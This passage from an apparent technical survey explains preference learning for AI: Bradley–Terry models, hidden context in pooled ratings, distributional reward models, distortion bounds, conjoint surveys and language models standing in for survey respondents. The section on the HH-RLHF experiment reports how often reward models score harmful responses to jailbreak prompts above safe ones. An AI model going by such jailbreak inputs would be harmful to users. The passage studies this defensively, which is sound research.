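A random-utility model splits the value that drives a choice into two parts. When stakeholder s looks at answer y, she acts on

U_s(y) = V_s(y) + ε(y),

where V_s is her latent utility and ε is noise, such as haste or misreading. She picks A over B if U_s(A) is greater than U_s(B), which happens when the noise in B's favour, ε(B) − ε(A), is smaller than V_s(A) − V_s(B). How often that happens depends on the shape of the noise. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, make the standard assumption that each ε independently follows a type-I extreme value distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so

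P(s picks A over B) = σ(V_s(A) − V_s(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A utility difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Bradley–Terry is the two-answer case of the Plackett–Luce model from the previous section, where an answer's strength is e^V.

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 100 patients with the same values compare A and B, and 86 pick B. If B's utility exceeds A's by d, the probability of this result is proportional to σ(d)^86 × (1 − σ(d))^14. This probability is highest when σ(d) = 0.86, so the estimate of d is ln(86/14), or about 1.8. With many answers, the software adjusts all the utilities together to maximize the sum of the log probabilities of the choices.

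The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes nothing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) removes this ambiguity by setting each user's average score across all items to zero, which doesn't change any ranking. However, a patient who finds all three answers useless can make the same choices as one who finds them all excellent, so comparisons alone can't show that every answer is bad.

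The unit is also arbitrary unless the analyst fixes the noise level. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) models the probability that a person picks one answer over another as σ(β × difference in value), where a larger β means that people pick the better answer more reliably. In the invented table, the patient values B at 0.84 and A at 0.66, a difference of 0.18. She picks B 86% of the time if β is 10, but 54% of the time if β is 1. An analyst who observes 86% learns only that β times the difference is about 1.8. So a patient with strong preferences who reads carelessly can look the same as one with weak preferences who reads carefully. Puech and colleagues assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Some systems instead use an anchor variable, a signal whose meaning is already established.

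The results also depend on which comparisons reach the dataset. Chen and colleagues apply their model to an online wine retailer, where they treat a customer as preferring the categories she bought to those she didn't. But she may never have seen some of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that both items in a pair were visible and weight each comparison by the inverse, so a comparison with a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times. They report better recommendations than a popularity-based benchmark, especially for products the customer had not bought before. The correction works only if the recorded features of the items explain what customers saw.

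### When nobody records who chose

So far, everyone making the comparisons has had the same values. Suppose instead that 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 5 units. Without noise, each user picks their favourite and A wins 60 to 40. But A's average utility minus B's is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so B is worth more on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices wrongly puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

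No method could recover the average from the same data. If the 40% preferred B by only 1 unit, everyone would make the same choices, but A's average utility would be 0.2 units higher than B's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version. For any method that learns one score per answer from noise-free comparisons, there is some population whose average utilities rank the answers differently from the learned scores, even with unlimited data.

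Noise in users' choices can help because it reflects how strongly they prefer an answer. If users choose with logistic noise and β is 1, the 60% who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, because their preference is mild, while the 40% who prefer B pick it more than 99% of the time. A's share falls to 44% and B moves ahead, but the fitted difference is only 0.24, compared with a true average difference of 1.4. Once β rises above about 1.6, A wins again, because even users with a mild preference then express it reliably.

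Ratings carry more information than comparisons about how strongly people prefer an answer, provided that people use the scale in similar ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to reported utilities by least squares recovers the average utility even when the data don't record who reported them. Suppose 60% of raters give A four stars and B three, while the other 40% give A one star and B five. B then has the higher average, 3.8 to 2.8. If the 40% instead give A three stars and B four because they rarely use the ends of a scale, A has the higher average, 3.6 to 3.4.

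Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on all customers' pooled choices mentions the grant less often, which slightly improves the experience of the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

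### Why the result is a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare every pair of three or more answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. This holds no matter how the raters differ.

If the example also includes a third answer, C, the order of A and B can change. Suppose the 60% rank A above B above C, and the 40% rank B above C above A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. B now comes first, although A still beats it head to head. This is the rank averaging from the previous section, in which a third answer can decide the order of the other two. Here the minority's preference for B over A counts for more because the minority puts C between them.

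The rule also rewards dishonesty. If everyone in the majority claims to prefer C to B, the counts become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). According to *The Sign Estimator*, the general fault of the standard fit is that it gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. The paper proposes a different estimator.

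### Predicting a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score for each answer with a distribution of scores. One version predicts the distribution's mean and variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility levels. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible, where the probability of choosing an answer is the probability that a utility drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other answer's. A wide distribution suggests that a hidden factor affects how people judge the answer.

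The first test was an artificial problem in which every option is a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own value to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its value half the time and nothing the other half, so its average utility also equals its value. Standard preference learning followed the Borda count instead of average utility, which is about 0.89 for the option 0.79 and 0.50 for the option 0.9. The distributional model correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, whose utility varies.

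Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. For half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. A model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction the raters followed. To test whether this matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. The jailbreak rate is how often a scoring model gives the harmful response the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its ranking matches that of human raters on ordinary prompts.

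| Scoring model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

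The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so a response gets a low score if it would be very bad under some hidden context. The improvement comes from this rule, since the distributional models that used the mean instead preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did.

The models' estimates also showed that the combined data mixed two objectives. The mean-and-variance model attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the responses themselves, rather than to hidden context, for the helpful half and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for both together. For the categorical model, the corresponding shares were 63%, 53% and 41%.

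This is good evidence that a mixture of instructions leaves a detectable trace, but it is weaker evidence about people. The hidden context in the experiment was the instruction, which a developer could record. A developer could also avoid mixing instructions by collecting separate comparisons for each criterion. The experiment tested scoring models choosing between ready-made responses, not chatbots trained with those models. Later work examined the more basic question of whether a wide distribution means that people disagree or that each person is unsure.

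### What an anonymous choice can't show

Suppose users split 50–50 between A and B. They may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single choices from anonymous raters can't separate these cases, however many choices there are. A developer should average out the noise if choices are random, personalise answers if people firmly disagree, and ask more questions if they are undecided. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds a moral concern. When someone like the nurse, who could not rank A against B, is forced to choose, the data record that choice exactly as they would a decisive one, although it may deserve less authority.

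Asking people the same question twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, lasting disagreement is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. If users split 50–50, two people picked at random disagree half the time. If individuals also contradict themselves half the time, the lasting disagreement is 0. If they contradict themselves only 10% of the time, it is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. Adding a "neither" option shows how many people have no preference.

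The repeat test assumes that a person's second choice is independent of her first, apart from her stable preferences. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it to be consistent, noise will look like a stable preference. The test may also need a lot of data. By Saravanan and colleagues' formula, about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 single choices and 1,000 choices with the "neither" option are enough to guarantee the right action with 95% confidence for one pair of answers, if both quantities are at least 0.1 from the thresholds for action. Such guarantees are conservative. In simulations, the researchers used at most 64 repeats per pair, but on more clearly separated cases. They did not test the method on human raters.

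Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study the related problem of whether an analyst can recover the mix of user types in a population. They assume that each user's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose half the users have weights w and the other half have −w. If t is the utility difference between answers A and B under w, the first type picks A with probability σ(t) and the second picks A with probability σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The average is always one half, so the same data would come from a population split evenly between any other weights and their opposites, or from one with no preferences at all.

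Letting each user choose among three answers removes the ambiguity. Suppose three answers differ only in length, which scores −1, 0 and 1, and that half the users give length a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. The short and long answers then each get 44% of the choices, and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. The medium answer's low share shows that users disagree about length, even though they would split evenly between any two of the answers.

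Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. It assumes logistic noise and requires at least three options, enough variation in every feature, and users whose weights are unrelated to the answers they see. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) obtains a similar result for normally distributed noise that can be correlated between answers. In that setting, having users choose the best of three answers is both necessary and sufficient.

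Many comparisons by one person can also reveal her weights, but only if the comparisons are varied enough. A and B both score 0.9 on correctness, so even a thousand comparisons between them would reveal nothing about a patient's weight on correctness. A, B and C provide only two independent comparisons, because the difference between A and C follows from the other two differences. Recovering five weights for one question takes at least six suitably different answers, and enough repeated choices to estimate the probabilities. Recovering one person's weights for a reward model with thousands of features would take far more comparisons than anyone will make.

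To test whether three-way choices help, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice among phrases from a personality test. The algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. With two-way choices, the best models for the two opposite types predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of their preferences, barely above chance. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58.4%, while the figure for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposite types. The third option therefore helped with the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to these models remained, so a proof that unlimited data would suffice is a poor guide to how well the method works with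 one choice per user.

### Giving each person her own weights

If the data do record who chose, an analyst can give each stakeholder her own weights on features that everyone shares:

r_s(x, y) = w_s · φ(x, y).

φ(x, y) is a list of features of answer y to question x, and w_s is the list of weights that stakeholder s gives them. With the five qualities as features, this is the weighted sum from the first section. The difference is that the computer can also learn the features, by finding the few directions that best explain many people's choices. A new user then needs only a handful of comparisons, because the system has to estimate her weights but not the features. *LoRe* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposed very similar models of this kind at about the same time. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026)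 builds on LoRe, with the aim of predicting choices in diverse datasets better than a single reward model can.

Learned features need not match anything a person would recognise. If a model has two features, an analyst can replace them with their sum and difference and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. The analyst therefore needs further evidence to interpret a weight of 0.4 on the second learned feature as "she cares about grounding". Chen and colleagues' wine model compromises by combining personal weights on named attributes, such as country of origin, with a few learned features for whatever those attributes miss. An evaluator of AI answers could do the same, using the five qualities as the named attributes.

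Puech and colleagues tested personal weights in a simulated tutoring service. Each student asks 24 questions and, after each one, picks between two answers written in different teaching styles, drawn from a set of six. The system keeps seven weights per student, one for each style and one for how well the style suits the question. It learns which weights are common from earlier students, then adapts them to the current one. On students and topics not seen during development, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random styles. This was 54% to 57% of what the best fixed weights for each student, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. Those weights would still have left roughly a fifth of the loss, partly because students' preferences varied from question to question in ways that seven features could not express.

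The students were language models playing characters. On 204 comparisons, the simulated student agreed with two of the authors 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The simulation therefore gives a reasonable guess at what a described student would choose. However, the characters had fixed written preferences, so the experiment can't show that real students have stable weights to learn. Puech and colleagues also found the benefit without any stated weights, as would be the case for a real tutor.

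Another option is to describe the stakeholder in words and let a language model work out what she would prefer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented user profiles, based on answers to the World Values Survey and preferences about style. The best of six models from that time picked the right answer less than 75% of the time when it had the full profile of about 200 statements, and more than 99% of the time when it had only the relevant ones. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with the relevant information. The gap still suggests that these models struggled to identify which facts about a person were relevant to a particular answer.

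Personal weights also don't solve the problem of units. Doubling all of a patient's weights has the same effect on her choices as doubling her β. Her choices can therefore show that she cares four times as much about harm avoidance as about completeness, but not whether she cares more about harm avoidance than the clinician does. Adding up their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, requires comparing the two people's weights on a common scale.

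### How much value comparisons can lose

The 60–40 example shows that comparisons can favour the wrong answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They put everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, and assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on her own utilities, with the same β for all users. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it achieves half of it.

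In the central example, β = 5 and a small group has an intense preference. Twenty percent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A, but the majority picks the other answer only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. These effects cancel, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others. A method that uses only one choice per user therefore can't identify A as the best answer except by luck.

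Gölz and colleagues show that when there are many answers and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

They also prove that the standard approach, which picks the answer with the highest Borda count, never does worse than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
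|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss grows as users choose more consistently, because a mild preference and an intense one then produce the same choice. A regained its lead in the 60–40 example for the same reason.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. It achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Under the same requirement, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, one of three answers appears in most of the comparisons, but the trained model can hardly ever produce it. The reward model fits the comparisons with this answer well but scores the other two inaccurately,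 and those are the only ones the language model can realistically produce.

The results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from users with different needs. In the worst case, another model on the list could have about β times the average utility of the top model. This worst case is taken over all possible populations, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how close real users come to it.

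### When one model is enough

A developer can reasonably reply that real disagreement is rarely so lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the standard fit ranks answers by average utility if users' deviations from each answer's average utility are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. This covers ordinary noise and differences in taste that are equally large for every answer. It doesn't cover the Pell Grant example, where people's values differ far more for one kind of content than for the rest.

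Some evidence suggests that a single model can predict choices nearly as well as several. Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate users from each country. One model for everybody predicted 73.0% of choices on average across the four countries. Their method for discovering types of users reached 73.5%, and separate models trained with the true country labels reached 74.0%. But accuracy counts every choice equally, so it can't show whether the single model's few extra errors fell on people who cared a great deal. The polls also concern politics and religion rather than the quality of answers.

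Giving less weight to intense preferences can even be desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A triage service might not want a small group's passion for herbal remedies to outweigh everyone else's mild preference for standard advice. But whose intensity should count is an ethical judgement, and one is built into a Borda count without anyone having decided it.

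Before it pays for personalised models, a hospital can check whether its patients' preferences consistently differ. It can keep collecting single anonymous comparisons from most patients and ask a smaller group to judge some of the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If those patients contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, separate models would mostly be fitting noise.

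## Surveys that ask stakeholders to trade qualities off

When real answers hardly differ in a quality, as A and B hardly differ in correctness, stakeholders' choices between them reveal little about how much they value it. A survey designer can instead invent two answers, one accurate but hard to read and the other clear but less accurate, and ask stakeholders to choose between them.

Asking people how much each quality matters is simpler, but it doesn't make them choose between qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed such ratings from 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality, 86.8 for fluency and 80.5 for safety. Someone can rate all four at 90 without considering which she would give up. Like the weights in the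 first section, these ratings mean little without a range for each quality.

### From choices to part-worths

Conjoint analysis asks people to trade qualities off by choosing between whole alternatives. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes it as a family of stated-preference methods in which people make repeated choices between alternatives that vary systematically. The designer picks several qualities, sets a few levels for each, and combines the levels into profiles. Respondents see two or three profiles at a time and choose one. The analyst then fits a random-utility model, like those in the previous section, to estimate how much each level of each quality adds to a profile's value. This amount is the level's part-worth, and in the basic model a profile's value is the sum of its levels' part-worths.

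Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, used this method with 957 gynaecology patients at a hospital in Hebei, China. The chatbots varied on six qualities with two to five levels each, giving 3,200 possible combinations. The researchers selected 25 and paired one of them with each of the other 24. Each woman saw six of these pairs, plus one repeat, and could choose either chatbot or neither.

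| Quality | Part-worths | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Response accuracy | 60%: 0; 70%: 0.561; 80%: 0.511; 90%: 0.637; 100%: 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Practical usefulness | very impractical: 0; less practical: 0.180; more practical: 0.584; very practical: 1.085 | 1.085 |
| Ease of understanding | harder: 0; difficult: 0.207; easier: 0.725; very easy: 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Content | gender: 0; maternity: 0.247; daily health care: 0.664; diseases: 0.751 | 0.751 |
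| Collects background information | yes: 0; no: 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Monthly cost | −0.095 per yuan | 1.9 over 0–20 yuan |

Suppose two chatbots differ only in that one is 100% accurate and "more practical", while the other is 90% accurate and "very practical". Their part-worths add up to 1.524 and 1.722. The difference of 0.198 means about 55% of the women who pick one of the two should pick the second. Dividing the difference by 0.095 gives about 2 yuan, so the women would be evenly split if the second chatbot cost that much more per month. The same division gives Wang and colleagues' estimate that going from 60% to 100% accuracy is worth 9.9 yuan a month, or about $1.40.

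This division also removes a problem from the previous section. People who choose carelessly have smaller part-worths for everything, including money, so the ratio of two part-worths doesn't depend on how carefully they chose. Amounts of money therefore have a clearer unit than raw part-worths. But they don't show whose gain matters more, because a rich patient may offer to pay more than a poor one for an improvement that both need equally.

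The accuracy figures suggest that a plain weighted sum would fit these women's preferences poorly. Moving from 60% to 70% accuracy adds 0.561, more than half of the total gain, while moving from 70% to 90% adds only 0.076. The standard errors are about 0.16, so the small dip at 80% is probably noise, but the large gain from 60% to 70% is harder to explain that way.

Wang and colleagues rank the qualities by "percent importance", the gap between a quality's best and worst levels as a share of the total of all the gaps. Usefulness accounts for 28%, accuracy for 24% and cost for only 2.5%. But the figure for cost is based on the effect of a single yuan, while prices in the survey ranged from 0 to 20. Over that range, the gap for cost is 1.9, the largest of the six. Recalculating the shares from the same women's choices gives about 34% for cost, 19% for usefulness and 17% for accuracy. A developer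 who read only the published shares might conclude that patients hardly mind paying.

The survey's results may not apply to other people, because Wang and colleagues recruited whoever was available at one hospital. They note that patients there probably have an unusual interest in information about diseases. They also told respondents how accurate each chatbot was. A patient reading a real answer usually can't tell, so the survey measures how much she would value accuracy if she knew about it. In that respect, it is better evidence of her latent utility than a star rating, though it is less useful for predicting which answer she would pick on her phone.

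### Surveys of other groups

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices, picking one of two subscription plans or neither. The plans varied in price, in whether humans reviewed conversations, in whether the company trained models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Users valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and avoiding training at $2.97. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive. The value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed with sensitivity.

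Sponsorship is the only one of these features that concerns what an answer contains. The survey didn't vary correctness or completeness, so it can't show how many errors a user would accept to avoid advertising. It illustrates that a stakeholder's values can depend on the task, so a single set of weights for "American users" would hide a difference of nearly $6 a month.

Evidence from clinicians is thinner. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Preferences of Chinese Dermatologists for Large Language Model Responses*, surveyed dermatologists about answers to clinical questions on psoriasis. The doctors valued accuracy most, and also considered traceability and logic critical, especially in primary hospitals. Traceability is close to grounding, so this is some evidence that clinicians want both accuracy and grounding. But the survey ranks these qualities without measuring how much of one doctors would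 give up for more of another, so an evaluator can't use it to decide between an answer that is slightly more accurate and one with much better sources.

None of these surveys varies correctness, grounding, completeness, harm avoidance and economy together. A hospital that wanted weights for all five would need to run its own survey.

### Turning part-worths into benchmark weights

Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes building such surveys into benchmarks. Stakeholders would choose between hypothetical sets of benchmark results, such as a system with few errors and slow responses against a faster one with more errors. For stakeholder h, the value of a profile x is

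U_h(x) = α_h + Σ_k Σ_ℓ β_{h,kℓ} d_{kℓ}(x).

Here x is a profile of results, whereas in earlier sections it was a user's question. d_{kℓ}(x) equals 1 if the profile has level ℓ of metric k and 0 otherwise, β_{h,kℓ} is the part-worth of that level, and α_h is a baseline. The formula adds up one part-worth per metric, as in the chatbot example.

Waggoner then needs one weight for each metric. He first adds up the part-worths of all its levels:

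u_{h,k} = Σ_ℓ β_{h,kℓ}.

An increasing function g turns this sum into a weight, w_{hk} = g(u_{h,k}). His suggestions for g are the exponential function, the logistic function, and a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To pool groups, he gives each an importance a_h, such as its population size, and adds up their weights:

w̄_k = Σ_h a_h w_{hk}.

Dividing by the sum of the a_h gives an average instead. The full framework, H-Bench, also lets metrics and stakeholders influence one another through a network, and updates the weights as preferences or systems change. An ordinary leaderboard with fixed weights is a special case. Waggoner's case for the proposal is only mathematical so far, with no survey data or other empirical results.

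Adding up the levels is a weak step because choices depend only on differences between part-worths. An analyst can add 1 to every level of accuracy and subtract 1 from the baseline without changing any prediction, but with five levels this raises the sum for accuracy by 5. Waggoner acknowledges this arbitrary constant and proposes normalising the levels, but he doesn't specify how. The Hebei data show why the choice of normalisation matters.

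| Coding of the same choices | Sum for accuracy | Sum for usefulness | Range for accuracy | Range for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst level set to 0 | 2.65 | 1.85 | 0.940 | 1.085 |
| Best level set to 0 | −2.05 | −2.49 | 0.940 | 1.085 |
| Levels average 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.940 | 1.085 |

The third coding is common. *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, a German conjoint survey, reports part-worths of this kind, with treatment by AI averaging −54.0 for men and −60.8 for women. Under this coding, the part-worths for each quality's levels always sum to zero, so every metric would get the same weight whichever g the benchmark used, and the survey would have no effect on the weights.

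Even with the worst level set to 0, the sum partly depends on how many levels the designer included. Accuracy had five levels and usefulness had four, which helps accuracy rank above usefulness. Using the range between the best and worst levels avoids both problems and ranks usefulness first.

The range still depends on which levels the survey covered. If the women had seen only chatbots with 90% or 100% accuracy, the same part-worths would give accuracy a range of about 0.30. An evaluator must therefore match the range in the survey to the range on the benchmark, as with the swing weights in the first section. She could also use the part-worths directly instead of weights. U_h(x) gives a value for any combination of levels, and interpolation would extend it to scores between them. This would preserve the large step from 60% to 70% accuracy, which a single weight would understate.

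Pooling also gives more influence to respondents who choose more consistently. Suppose clinicians choose consistently and get weights of 4 on completeness and 1 on harm avoidance. Patients care about the two in the opposite proportions but choose less consistently, and get 0.5 and 2. If the groups count equally, the pooled weights are 4.5 for completeness and 3 for harm avoidance, and completeness gets the larger weight only because the clinicians' answers were less noisy. Rescaling each group's weights to add up to 1 before pooling gives a tie. Dividing by the sum of the a_h, as in Waggoner's average, doesn't help, because it shrinks both pooled weights by the same factor.

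A benchmark metric may also fail to measure what respondents had in mind. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared PRISM participants' stated priorities with their later ratings of 29,347 responses on a 100-point scale. Participants who prioritized a quality more gave little or no extra credit to responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to match it (an average effect of 0.08 points). They did give extra credit to responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality (an average effect of 0.93 points).

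This is partly a warning about crude metrics, since the text measure for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words and was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought a response was. A score from expert fact-checkers might match people's priorities better. The participants had also rated importance directly instead of making trade-offs. Still, a survey weight for "factuality" can't be assumed to apply to a benchmark column just because the two share a name.

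### Checking answers that have no known truth

A patient's answer to "Would you pay 10 yuan for this chatbot?" can't be checked against a known correct answer. Economists have the same problem when they ask people what a cleaner river is worth, because it has no market price. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) describe how stated-preference economists judge such answers and argue that the same tests can apply to language models.

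Some of the tests resemble the validity checks that Wallach and colleagues propose for quality scores. A survey has content validity if its questions describe the choice clearly and credibly, and convergent validity if different ways of measuring the same value agree. Criterion validity compares stated values with something closer to the truth, such as real payments. Theoretical validity requires survey responses to change in the direction theory predicts. People should be less willing to buy as the price rises, and they should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one it contains. The second requirement is called a scope test, and for AI answers it amounts to respecting Pareto dominance. Reliability means getting similar results when the survey is repeated.

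Economists also consider whether respondents have a reason to answer honestly. A question is incentive-compatible if honesty is the respondent's best strategy, and consequential if she believes her answer matters. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses a procedure with both properties. Participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it gets access at that cost, and anyone who bid less gets nothing. Someone who values an assistant at £5 gains nothing by bidding £3, because her bid doesn't affect the price and she would miss out if the subscription cost £4. If she bid £7, she could end up paying £6. The choices in Wang and colleagues' and Zou's surveys were hypothetical, so their money values lack this safeguard against misreporting.

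### Six models advise a household

To try the tests on language models, Alexander and Kling used a survey that Vossler and colleagues published in 2023 about water quality in three American river basins. Each model had to advise a four-person household whether to vote for a policy that would improve the water but add a fixed annual tax for five years. Alexander and Kling combined nine policies, ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes. They asked each of six models for ten independent votes on every combination, 16,200 votes in total.

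They chose the role of adviser because an adviser who recommends paying less for a strictly larger improvement has made a mistake, whereas a person who values the larger improvement less may be confused or may just have odd preferences.

In the price test, some models responded to price much more than others. In the first round, with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws, even when the policy cost $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. In most of the scenarios, neither model's votes can be used to estimate what the policy is worth. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes less often as the price rose, falling to 0% and 8% at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the policy concerned a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price when it concerned the household's own watershed.

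Alexander and Kling measured each policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. One scope test compared two standards of water quality, where the stricter standard delivered everything the weaker one did and more. Across all six models, the only violation was within sampling noise. Another test compared the local watershed with the whole region, which contains it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local part in five out of eight. In 69 comparisons, estimated value never fell as income rose. However, many values at the highest income were above $3,000, the highest tax in the survey, which made this test easier to pass.

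Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every theoretical test that could be scored, but their values were far from people's. At an income of $75,000, estimates from a logistic model averaged about four times the human means for Sonnet 5 and about six times for Terra.

| Improvement of one quality level | Human mean | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local watershed | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
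| Distant watershed | $165 | $462 | $925 |
| Whole region | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |

The comparison is approximate because the human means are in 2021 dollars and average over watersheds of different sizes, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The human means are also slightly lower for the region than for the local watershed, though the difference is within sampling error. On this test, the models look more coherent than the survey's respondents.

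The question format also affected the answers. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked four older models for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although when asked to vote, it said yes to $3,000 every time, even at a lower income. Letting it reason before giving a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

Alexander and Kling stress that passing their tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. A model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income, reduced for distance, without weighing the policy. It might also have learned from economics papers which answers pass such tests. Failure is more informative, but they note that they always listed "No" before "Yes", so a bias towards one option could explain why some models voted yes at nearly every price.

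### Models in place of stakeholders

These results matter for evaluators who want to save money by surveying language models instead of people. According to *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a conjoint study of one product typically takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks. The paper proposes surveying perhaps 10% of the usual number of respondents and simulating the rest with language models.

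For that to work, a model must at least describe one stable set of values for the person it stands in for. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt described someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. Some questions asked for the most that person would pay for an item. Others named two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

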